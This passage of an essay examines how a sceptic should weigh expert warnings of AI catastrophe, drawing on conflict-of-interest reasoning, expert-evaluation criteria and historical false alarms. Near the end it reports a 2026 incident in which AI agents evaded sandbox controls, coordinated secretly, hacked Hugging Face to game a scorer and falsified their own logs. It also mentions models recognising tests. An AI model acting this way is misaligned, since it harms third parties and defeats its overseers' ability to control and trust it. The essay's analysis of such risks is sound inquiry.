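Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports on research funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those on research funded by drug companies. The companies may have tested more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. If money did influence the reports, a favourable report funded by a company is weaker evidence than it looks, while an unfavourable one is probably stronger, because the company had a reason to avoid it.

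It is less clear what financial interest would lead people to say about AI. The *Nature* editorial suggested that alarm helps technology companies. If that fully explained the warnings from people at these companies, they would give them whether or not they were worried, and the sceptic should ignore those warnings. One way to test this is to look at people who lose money by warning about AI.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". In *Scoop*, an interview for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity became his to keep. He told her that he therefore had nothing to gain by inflating Anthropic's value.

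This makes it hard to believe he was promoting Anthropic. But he still has equity in OpenAI, so he would profit if alarm raised the value of AI companies in general, and lose money if alarm lowered it. His announcement also got more than 115 million views, and some people would give up a lot for that much attention.

Even if Coxon gained nothing, what he gave up is evidence that he is sincere. It is much weaker evidence that he is right, since people have given up far more than equity for false beliefs. The sceptic needs to know how often people in Coxon's position become this frightened when there is nothing to fear. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. His worry on that point was a forecast of what the pressure to race would lead companies to do later.

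Coxon did report something that other people can check, which is that AI models can now detect when someone is testing them. That matters because a model might behave better in a test than in use. The sceptic can change her mind because of a claim like this without trusting Coxon at all.

A researcher who resigns attracts much more attention than the colleagues who stay, but one colleague who stayed at Anthropic replied to Coxon's resignation. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence",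 meaning AI far more capable than people.

This is hard to see as advertising, because few companies attract customers by admitting they can't solve their main safety problem. But the admission does suit someone whose team works on that problem, and Goldman warns that research communities may exaggerate their findings to attract funding. People also rarely choose such a job unless they already think AI is dangerous. Hubinger was also agreeing with a recent colleague, so the sceptic should not count their views as independent.

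The marketing theory also implies that people in the industry would sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon claimed the opposite. In a passage of his announcement reproduced in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear privately. This is one man's account of private conversations, so it deserves only a little weight.

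A sceptic who still suspects a sales pitch can ignore every alarm from people who might profit from an AI company's success. That would exclude the executives, Hubinger and, because of his equity in OpenAI, Coxon. Some alarm would remain, since Price points out that the people who worry about existential risk from AI include leading scientists from universities as well as from industry. The sceptic would have to be just as strict about reassurance, because companies have an even more obvious reason to tell customers and regulators that their products are safe. So the marketing theory is a good reason to discount what companies say, but it does not explain all of the alarm.

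### Choosing between experts

When experts contradict each other, Goldman thinks a layperson can draw on five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who are qualified to judge experts think of them, including the degrees they have awarded them
- signs of interest or bias
- their track records

A layperson often can't tell whether the technical steps in an argument are true, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman takes this as a sign that the first expert knows more, though he warns that practised debaters can seem better informed than they are.

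He thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence, and explains how a non-expert can use them. Few people can say today whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, he must know something that other people don't, and we can give some credit to the students he has trained. This can't work for human extinction, so the sceptic would have to use smaller predictions by the same people. For example, if the alarmed specialists had said years ago that AI models would learn to recognise tests, and the calm ones had ruled it out, that would count in favour of the alarmed.

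Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, sets out criteria to help people with a high-school education and web access judge whether a scientist is in a position to know, is honest, and answers critics. She ranks expertise from laypeople at the bottom, through scientists trained in other fields, to active researchers in the field and then its leaders. The weight they deserve rises most steeply near the top.

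Conflicts of interest, faked data and misleading quotation count against a scientist's honesty. Scientists fail to answer their critics if they refuse to share their data, take their ideas to the press before putting them to other experts, or keep repeating claims that others have refuted. Anderson gives the example of a man who says there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. When a palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, the man repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that he has not answered the palaeontologist.

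Anderson advises laypeople to accept a view once a large majority of trustworthy experts with different backgrounds agree on it, even if a few scientists dissent, and to suspend judgment until then. She tested her criteria on climate change and found the information she needed by starting from Wikipedia. It included a review of the scientific literature in which 75% of the papers endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25% took no position, and none rejected it.

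Some philosophers doubt that any of this helps much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that judging the experts instead of the issue won't reliably take a layperson from doubt to a better justified view. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes further. He cites evidence that experts have much the same biases as everyone else, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than a novice's, or even than chance. If that were generally true, expert alarm would have a ratio close to 1. But Kahneman and Klein's work suggests that experts' accuracy depends on the task, so Mizrahi's argument is stronger against an expert's hunch about an unprecedented disaster than against the expert's measurements.

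### A danger that belongs to no single field

Anderson's ranking works well for climate change because climate scientists are clearly the experts. It is harder to identify the experts on the chance that AI will destroy humanity. AI researchers know how models learn, and computer security specialists know how easily an attacker could break into a power grid. Economists, soldiers and political scientists know something about whether people would notice the danger in time and be able to stop it. A researcher could be near the top of Anderson's ranking for one of these questions and near the bottom for all the others. Engineered pandemics raise the same problem because a biologist may know what someone could make in a laboratory without knowing who would want to make it.

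The same problem weakens credentials in general. Price contrasts AI with the *Challenger* launch, where the engineers who gave the warning had designed the system they expected to fail. Nobody could have designed artificial general intelligence when he was writing, because it did not exist. NASA also had committees to assess the engineers' advice, though they did it badly, and AI had no comparable institutions in 2023.

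A sceptic will probably do best to divide the claim into parts and ask the people who study each one. She can ask AI researchers how quickly the models are improving and whether anyone can reliably control them. She can ask security specialists what a capable attacker could do, and historians or political scientists how governments have responded to sudden threats. If an AI researcher tells her that governments would never react in time, he is speaking as a well-informed layman. Someone still has to combine the answers, and there is no recognised qualification for doing that. The tournament's specialists in long-run risks to humanity came closest to having one, but people who study such risks for a living have usually chosen to do so because they worry about them.

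Researchers disagree widely about AI, so it does not meet Anderson's criteria for consensus, as climate change does. She would therefore tell the sceptic to suspend judgment. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 is a fairly confident judgment, so her advice does not support it. A wide range of estimates fits her advice better.

Anderson's criterion about answering critics is more useful here because we can apply it without knowing which field is the right one. Both sides may do badly on it. Coxon and Hubinger announced their fears on social media, and Narayanan and Kapoor published their objections in a newsletter, although they were also preparing a paper. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people in AI safety rely on forecasting where most scientists rely on peer review, and conclude that nobody has to defer to that community. If they had to trust someone, they would choose skilled forecasters over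 AI specialists because specialists did worse in earlier research, but the tournament's resolved questions have since weakened that reason.

### Meeting in the middle

Philosophers who write about disagreement usually start with peers, meaning two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen gives the example of friends who work out in their heads how to split a restaurant bill. One is confident that they each owe $43, and the other that they each owe $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident if neither is better at arithmetic. Adam Elga defends a similar rule, that a person should give a peer's opinion the same weight as her own.

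Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the evidence itself. If one friend added up the bill correctly, the figures on it still support her answer after she learns that the other friend disagrees. Kelly at first argued that someone who has read the evidence correctly may keep her view. He later accepted that a peer's disagreement is some evidence that she has made a mistake, and that she must weigh it with the rest of her evidence. He also argued that two people who have both misread the evidence can't become reasonable just by averaging their mistakes.

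Even the advice to meet in the middle is ambiguous when probabilities are small. Suppose the sceptic says 0.1% and a specialist says 10%. The ordinary average is about 5%. If they instead take the geometric mean of their odds, so that the sceptic multiplies and the specialist divides by the same factor, they meet at about 1%.

The sceptic and the specialist are not peers, because she has not studied the subject and he has. Kelly's view allows people to stick to their reading of the evidence, but she hasn't read the evidence yet. One of Elga's arguments helps her more. He points out that people who disagree about a question such as abortion usually disagree about many connected questions, so they may have no reason to regard each other as peers. Disagreement about AI seems to be like this, because people who are worried about it and people who are not have different views of how the world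 copes with shocks. But the specialist can use the same argument to discount her opinion.

The specialist's 10% is also harder to use than it looks, because it combines his evidence with his prior. If he started at 1 in 1,000, as she did, his evidence must have a likelihood ratio of about 111. If he started at 10%, his evidence on balance gives her no reason to change her estimate. So she should ask what he thought before he studied the subject, and what changed his mind.

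### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose three specialists each start at 1 in 1,000 and each have a separate piece of evidence with a ratio of 5. They explain their evidence to each other and all arrive at about 11%. This is the right answer, and the sceptic should adopt it if she trusts them and has no evidence of her own. But if she treats the three figures of 11% as independent findings, she will count each piece of evidence three times. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 11% takes a ratio of 125, so she will multiply by 125 three times and conclude that the probability of disaster is about 99.95%.

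The specialists could make the same mistake if they kept meeting and each treated the others' 11% as new information. Their estimates would rise at every meeting even though nobody had discovered anything. A group of calm people could lower their estimates in the same way by reassuring each other.

To avoid this, people can report both the conclusion they reached on their own and what they think after hearing everyone else. A listener should combine the independent conclusions and treat the later views as a single, shared opinion. The tournament helped by collecting forecasts before participants talked to each other. But Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasts in future rounds could move closer together without any new evidence, because when organisers reward people for predicting each other's forecasts, the last tournament's medians are an obvious place to start.

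The sceptic may also be counting evidence twice, if her 1 in 1,000 estimate and her doubts about the specialists are both based on the same record of false alarms.

After allowing for selection, shared arguments and the specialists who are calm, the sceptic might roughly count the alarmed AI specialists as one or two independent alarms, each five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. That would raise her estimate from 1 in 1,000 to between 0.5% and 2.4%. Someone who trusts the specialists more could defend a higher figure. Staying at exactly 1 in 1,000 would be harder to defend, because it requires their alarm to be no more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't.

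### Refusing to use a number

Narayanan and Kapoor regard estimates of extinction from AI as guesses and would object to presenting them to a government. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence, and that people should do the same when given a probability of doom.

Narayanan and Kapoor have looked at what forecasters offer as evidence. Some forecasters have compared human extinction with the extinction of animal species, or AI with the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither comparison shows whether people will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Others have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as the human brain, but that doesn't show whether people will lose control of it either. The reasons participants gave in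 the tournament included the possibility that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

They also think methods of scoring forecasts push estimates up. Under one standard method, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so someone who is unsure will give a higher number to be safe. Even without that fear, an honest forecaster who can't decide between 1% and 1 in a million should report the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but about 5,000 times the lower one.

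Officials may then misread the estimates. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. In their view, experts put precise numbers on vague fears, and policymakers come away from those numbers with only a vague fear.

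A reader of the essay added that it is often unclear what such a number assumes. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no equivalent baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of trying to sell them. A specialist who says 10% might mean the risk if people take no special precautions, or the risk left after everything he expects them to do.

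The usual reply is that refusing to use a number often amounts to using zero. Price argues that rough, disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Suppose a government considering a restriction on AI sets aside every estimate as unreliable and leaves AI unrestricted. It has done what it would have done if the risk were zero, or anywhere below the level that would justify the restriction. That level might be well above zero, but nobody has had to state or defend it.

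Narayanan and Kapoor recommend government policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, so nobody needs to estimate the risk to support them. But they also reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably make an existential catastrophe more likely, which is itself a guess about an unprecedented event.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, because they think a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Price puts it on whoever wants to set the danger aside. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that hospitals and courts deal with uncertainty in opposite ways. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid sending home someone who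 is having a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one.

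## How often have warnings of disaster proved right?

Nobody keeps a record of how often warnings of disaster come true. An emergency room can decide how many false alarms to accept because it has records of how many patients with chest pain were having heart attacks. The sceptic has no comparable figure to use as her prior, so she has to rely on individual cases and a few attempts to collect them.

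In each case we can ask whether the danger was real, and whether the people who could have done something about it acted on the warning:

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real, or was far smaller than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| They acted | Damage to the ozone layer; Covid-19 in Taiwan | Swine flu in the United States, 1976 |
| They did not act, or acted too late | The *Challenger* launch; Covid-19 in much of Europe and America | Mass famine in the 1970s; autism from the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |

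The year 2000 computer bug belongs in the top row because companies and governments spent heavily on it, but people still disagree about whether the warning was right, and so about which column it belongs in.

The table sorts cases by how they turned out, which nobody knew at the time. A warning that came true may have been a lucky guess, and one that came to nothing may have been reasonable. To judge the people involved, we have to ask what they could have known when they decided.

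### Warnings that people set aside

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through one of the joints. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had seen the danger. Six months before the launch, one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned his managers in a memo about the joint that without immediate action "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight", according to the text on the Online Ethics Center's website.

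On the eve of the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C). The engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Price recounts that a NASA manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and that Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the engineers' advice, the restriction NASA had put on launches in 1985 because of the seals, or Mulloy's waiver of that restriction for six flights in a row.

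The engineers' evidence was incomplete. They had no test showing that the joint would fail at 26°F, and gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight in warm weather. Boisjoly had accepted the earlier launches because bench tests suggested that the seals would hold during the first fraction of a second after ignition. A reasonable official could have doubted that the shuttle would be lost, but confidence that it would survive was much harder to justify.

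The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked people at NASA how likely they thought it was that a flight would end in disaster. As Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, working engineers said about 1 in 100 and managers said 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Yet 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful work might get the failure rate of a booster below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000. (The engineers didn't all agree with each other. For the shuttle's main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000 and NASA's own engineers 1 in 300.)

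The managers' main evidence was that earlier flights had returned safely. On one of them, hot gas had eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

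*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely was 79% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, and almost 100% if the managers were right. Those safe flights therefore favoured the managers' view by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68.

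In early 2020, anyone inclined to be calm about Covid-19 could point to similar alarms that had ended well. SARS, a disease caused by a related virus, killed fewer than 800 people in 2003 before health officials stopped it, and the flu pandemic of 2009 was milder than many had feared. At the end of January 2020, the World Health Organization had counted fewer than 10,000 confirmed cases of Covid-19, nearly all of them in China.

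But better evidence was already public. On 31 January, Joseph Wu and two colleagues in Hong Kong estimated in *The Lancet* that about 76,000 people in Wuhan had caught the virus by 25 January, and that the number was doubling roughly every six days. They warned that outbreaks in major cities around the world could become inevitable. An epidemic that doubles every six days grows more than a thousandfold in ten weeks, so the small number of confirmed cases outside China was not very reassuring. People could still hope that the lockdown of Wuhan would contain the virus, since nobody had tried anything like it before. But much of Europe and America did little in February to prepare in case it failed. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic had led to about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021.

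Taiwan had the same information and acted on it much sooner. On 31 December 2019, its health officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. Taiwan recorded seven deaths from Covid-19 in 2020, while Britain, with about three times as many people, recorded more than 70,000. Early action may not explain the whole difference, because Taiwan is an island and had suffered badly from SARS.

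### A confident dismissal

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Rutherford had discovered the atomic nucleus, so few people were better qualified to judge, and he had a good reason to be sceptical. Physicists at the time were splitting atoms by firing protons at them, and so few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released.

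Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was annoyed by a report of the speech and soon thought of another method. Neutrons, which Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and so on in a chain reaction. Szilard didn't know of any element that did this, but he patented the idea and had the patent kept secret because he feared that somebody would use it to make a bomb. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945.

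Rutherford was right about protons. His mistake was to go from "this method won't work" to "no method will", when a physicist who had read the same journals could think of another one within weeks. Szilard had only a possibility, and in 1933 it would have been reasonable to give it a fairly low probability. (He had also recently read a novel by H. G. Wells that described atomic bombs, so Rutherford could have complained that the idea came from science fiction.)

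People who worry about new technology like to tell this story, but it is only one case. Physicists have also dismissed many ideas that really were nonsense, and hardly anyone remembers those.

### Alarms that came to little

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed a few million. His fears had some basis, since the world's population was growing at about 2% a year and India had relied on American grain after two bad droughts. But Indian farmers were already planting new high-yield wheat varieties, and their 1968 harvest beat the previous record by about a third.

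Ehrlich's defenders say that people avoided the famines because they took hunger seriously. This is partly true, but plant breeders had begun the work in the 1940s, long before his book. Governments largely ignored his advice, which included cutting off food aid to countries he thought were beyond help. If they had followed it, they might have withheld food from India just as its farmers were starting to grow enough.

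In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who expected human ingenuity to keep resources cheap, bet Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over the next ten years. All five fell, and Ehrlich sent him a cheque for $576.07. Ehrlich's forecast of famine is better evidence against him than the bet, which people often treat as proof that Simon was right about population. Metal prices are a poor measure of hunger, and Simon was partly lucky. Economists who later reran the bet over other periods found that Ehrlich would have won in most decades since 1900.

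The swine flu alarm of 1976 began when twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey. One of them died after a forced march. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, officials knew that the soldiers had a new strain of flu resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. They also knew that new strains usually appeared at a low level late in one flu season and returned in force the next, and that none had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. There were also theories that major epidemics came every eleven years and that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years.

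These theories relied on only a few epidemics. Scientists based the eleven-year cycle on the epidemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968. That cycle would have put the next epidemic in 1979, but they expected it in 1977.

The experts President Gerald Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. A member of an official advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this, apparently because its leading members thought stored vaccine would reach people too late. Meanwhile, British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. The scientists running the programme knew about this result but went ahead.

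About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme in December after reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The syndrome affected between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 100,000 vaccinated people, compared with less than 1 in a million of everyone else. The government spent over $100 million on the programme and paid another $83 million in compensation.

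Officials had argued that the programme would cost little compared with earlier pandemics, such as the one in 1957, which killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was clearly wrong, even with hindsight, because much of the science of the time suggested that swine flu could return, and it might have killed millions if it had. That seems a fair defence of preparing for an epidemic, but it is a weaker defence of vaccinating everyone before any case had appeared outside Fort Dix.

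In the late 1990s, engineers warned that computers which stored years as two digits would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more finding and fixing the fault, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Critics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less to prepare and also had few problems. Others reply that those countries relied less on computers, or benefited from fixes that the makers of their software had already paid for.

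Both sides are partly right, because the warning combined two claims. The fault was certainly real. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield missed it and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But the experience of the unprepared countries suggests that the larger claim, that power grids and banking systems would collapse without a huge programme of repairs, was at least exaggerated.

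### An attempt to count false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is the best-known collection of warnings and covers fourteen hazards. They include radiation, with injuries first reported in 1896, and asbestos, with a clear warning in 1898. Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999.

All fourteen were missed warnings. The volume's editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. A second volume followed in 2013. Most of its cases were missed warnings too, as the European Environment Agency acknowledges, though the disaster-prevention website PreventionWeb counts five that show the benefits of responding quickly. The volumes are good evidence that people can ignore a sound warning for decades, but they can't show how often warnings are sound, because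 the editors looked for ones that people should have heeded.

Hansen and Tickner wrote their chapter for the second volume to correct this. The chapter builds on an earlier journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched for cases that somebody had described as a false alarm or health scare, interviewed experts, and collected 88. Most came from a few books and articles, several of them by critics of environmental regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the supposed danger and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the danger did not exist.

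| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | Measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, and American regulators required warning labels before researchers learned that the mechanism probably doesn't operate in people. Regulators also held back food irradiation, but later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a blight to destroy much of the crop again. The blight returned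 but did far less damage, probably because of the weather.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they used loose criteria to call risks real, treating disputed statistical associations as proven causes and deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Their list of real risks offers some support for this, since it includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that most food regulators consider safe. In defending the halt in building American nuclear plants, they also mention the high cost of nuclear electricity. That is a good reason not to build a plant, but it doesn't show whether people were right to fear accidents.

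Proving that something is harmless is also much harder than leaving the question open. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not a cause of cancer in people. If all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36.

The rule about regulators matters even more to the sceptic. In 1998 a study of twelve children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, and ten of the original study's authors withdrew their support for it. Hansen and Tickner don't count this as a false alarm because health agencies never stopped recommending the vaccine. Their rule makes sense in a study of regulation, but the sceptic wants to know how often warnings are wrong, and this warning was wrong. If she added to the 36 all eleven cases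 in which no regulator acted, more than half of the 88 would be false alarms. That would overcount them, since the eleven include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. The share of false alarms in the list could be anywhere from 5% to about half, depending on how one counts.

Even a perfect count of these 88 cases would not give a base rate, because each case was listed for having been called a false alarm in print, and regulators had usually examined the evidence before acting. Hansen and Tickner suggest that agencies act so slowly and need so much proof that they take few mistaken precautions. If so, the four false alarms show how cautious regulators are about regulating, and are weak evidence about the many warnings they rejected.

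The study does give the sceptic a reason to check her memory. Critics had listed damage to the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer as false alarms, but both are real. If her impression that "these things always come to nothing" comes from such critics, some of the warnings she remembers as false alarms were correct.

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who both worked on national security in the US government, chose their cases in the opposite way. Their book *Warnings* (2017) describes people who foresaw disasters, such as the flooding of New Orleans in 2005 and the Fukushima nuclear accident, but whom officials ignored. Clarke and Eddy look for features these people shared, such as expertise and a reliance on data, and use those features to judge people now warning of future disasters, including ones caused by AI.

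That method also needs a second group, people who had the same features but were wrong. If 80% of people who correctly predict disasters are experts with data, and so are 80% of people who predict disasters that never come, then being an expert with data has a likelihood ratio of 1. Ehrlich, for example, was a Stanford professor with plenty of data. The book is more useful as evidence about organisations, since it shows several ways officials can fail to listen to someone who turns out to be right.

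### Why there is no clean base rate

When a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, they also remove some of the evidence that the warning was right. Suppose that experts issue 100 warnings, 20 of them about real dangers, and that governments prevent 15 of those 20 disasters. Anyone who counts only the disasters that happened will conclude that 5% of the warnings were right, when the true figure is 20%. The better governments are at responding to warnings, the more foolish the people who issue them will look. The cost of precautions adds to this impression, because people have to pay it immediately but nobody can identify who was saved.

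Before we credit a warning with preventing a disaster, we need evidence of what would have happened without it. Anyone whose forecast fails can claim that people listened to it, as Ehrlich's defenders do. We have such evidence for the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in fridges and spray cans, would damage it. Scientists then measured the damage over Antarctica, and countries agreed in 1987 to limit the gases. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that this prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. These figures come from models, but the models rest on chemistry that people can test. The evidence about the year 2000 bug is much weaker, and the best of it comes from comparing countries.

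Forgotten false alarms distort the count in the other direction. Historians write about Szilard because of what happened in 1945, but not about the hundreds of people whose warnings came to nothing and harmed no one. If the example above leaves out 900 such warnings, the true figure is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Nobody knows how many there are, and it isn't clear what counts as a warning, for example whether to include a newspaper column that says the economy is heading for ruin.

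The worst disasters would also leave nobody to record them. If a hundred planets each had an even chance of destroying itself in a given century, about fifty would survive, and historians on every one of them would find that no warning of extinction had ever come true. Historians on a hundred perfectly safe planets would find the same thing. We therefore can't tell which kind of planet we live on from the failure of past extinction predictions alone. Smaller disasters and narrow escapes are more informative, because people survive to count them.

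To build a better record, someone would have to collect warnings as people make them, before the outcomes are known, and note what each one predicts and by when. That record would take decades to become useful and would still contain no extinctions. The sceptic can defend a rough view that most alarming claims are false, but the existing record doesn't support a figure as precise as 1 in 1,000.

### Predictions about AI that have come true

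People who warn that AI could destroy humanity have also made smaller predictions, which outsiders can check. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues warned of reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in how people score it instead of doing the task they intended. Others predicted that AI systems would try to gain access to more computers or information to pursue whatever goal they had, and would learn to deceive the people or programs checking on them.

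In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) did all of these things at once. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit security flaws in software, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

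Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them access to its records but did not pay them, and it could remove confidential information from what they published. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass their work anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, on a small scale.

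OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company knew in late May that models in testing were using a flaw to reach the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. The signals were a little like the eroded seals that engineers had noticed on shuttle flights that returned safely. To judge the staff fairly, though, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

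The people who predicted that AI systems would work together, break into a company's computers and hide the evidence deserve credit, and sceptics who thought this happened only in films have to change their minds. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, so hacking of this kind isn't limited to one company's models.

But the agents were trying to pass a test. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw in which an agent explained why it meant to tamper with its records, it was trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. To destroy humanity, AI systems would need aims that lasted beyond a single test, and would have to hide from people looking for them and defeat everyone who tried to stop them. The attack is some evidence about the first steps towards such a catastrophe, but very little about the final ones.

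Many researchers who don't expect a catastrophe also expected AI models to cheat. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* treats reward hacking as a common problem in training and testing, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. That is a fairly ordinary explanation for the incident, and engineers may be able to fix the problem. Suppose the sceptic thinks such an incident was 90% likely by now if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and 45% likely if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which would raise a 1% estimate of the chance of catastrophe to about 2%.

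A sceptical reader should also ask which predictions failed. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions it had already released.

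## How far can an argument that a disaster is very unlikely be trusted?

When there are no past cases to count, specialists sometimes calculate the chance of a disaster from theory, and their answer can be far lower than the sceptic's 1 in 1,000. Suppose physicists report that a new experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. The sceptic can't check their physics, but they are competent and honest, and nobody has found a mistake in the report.

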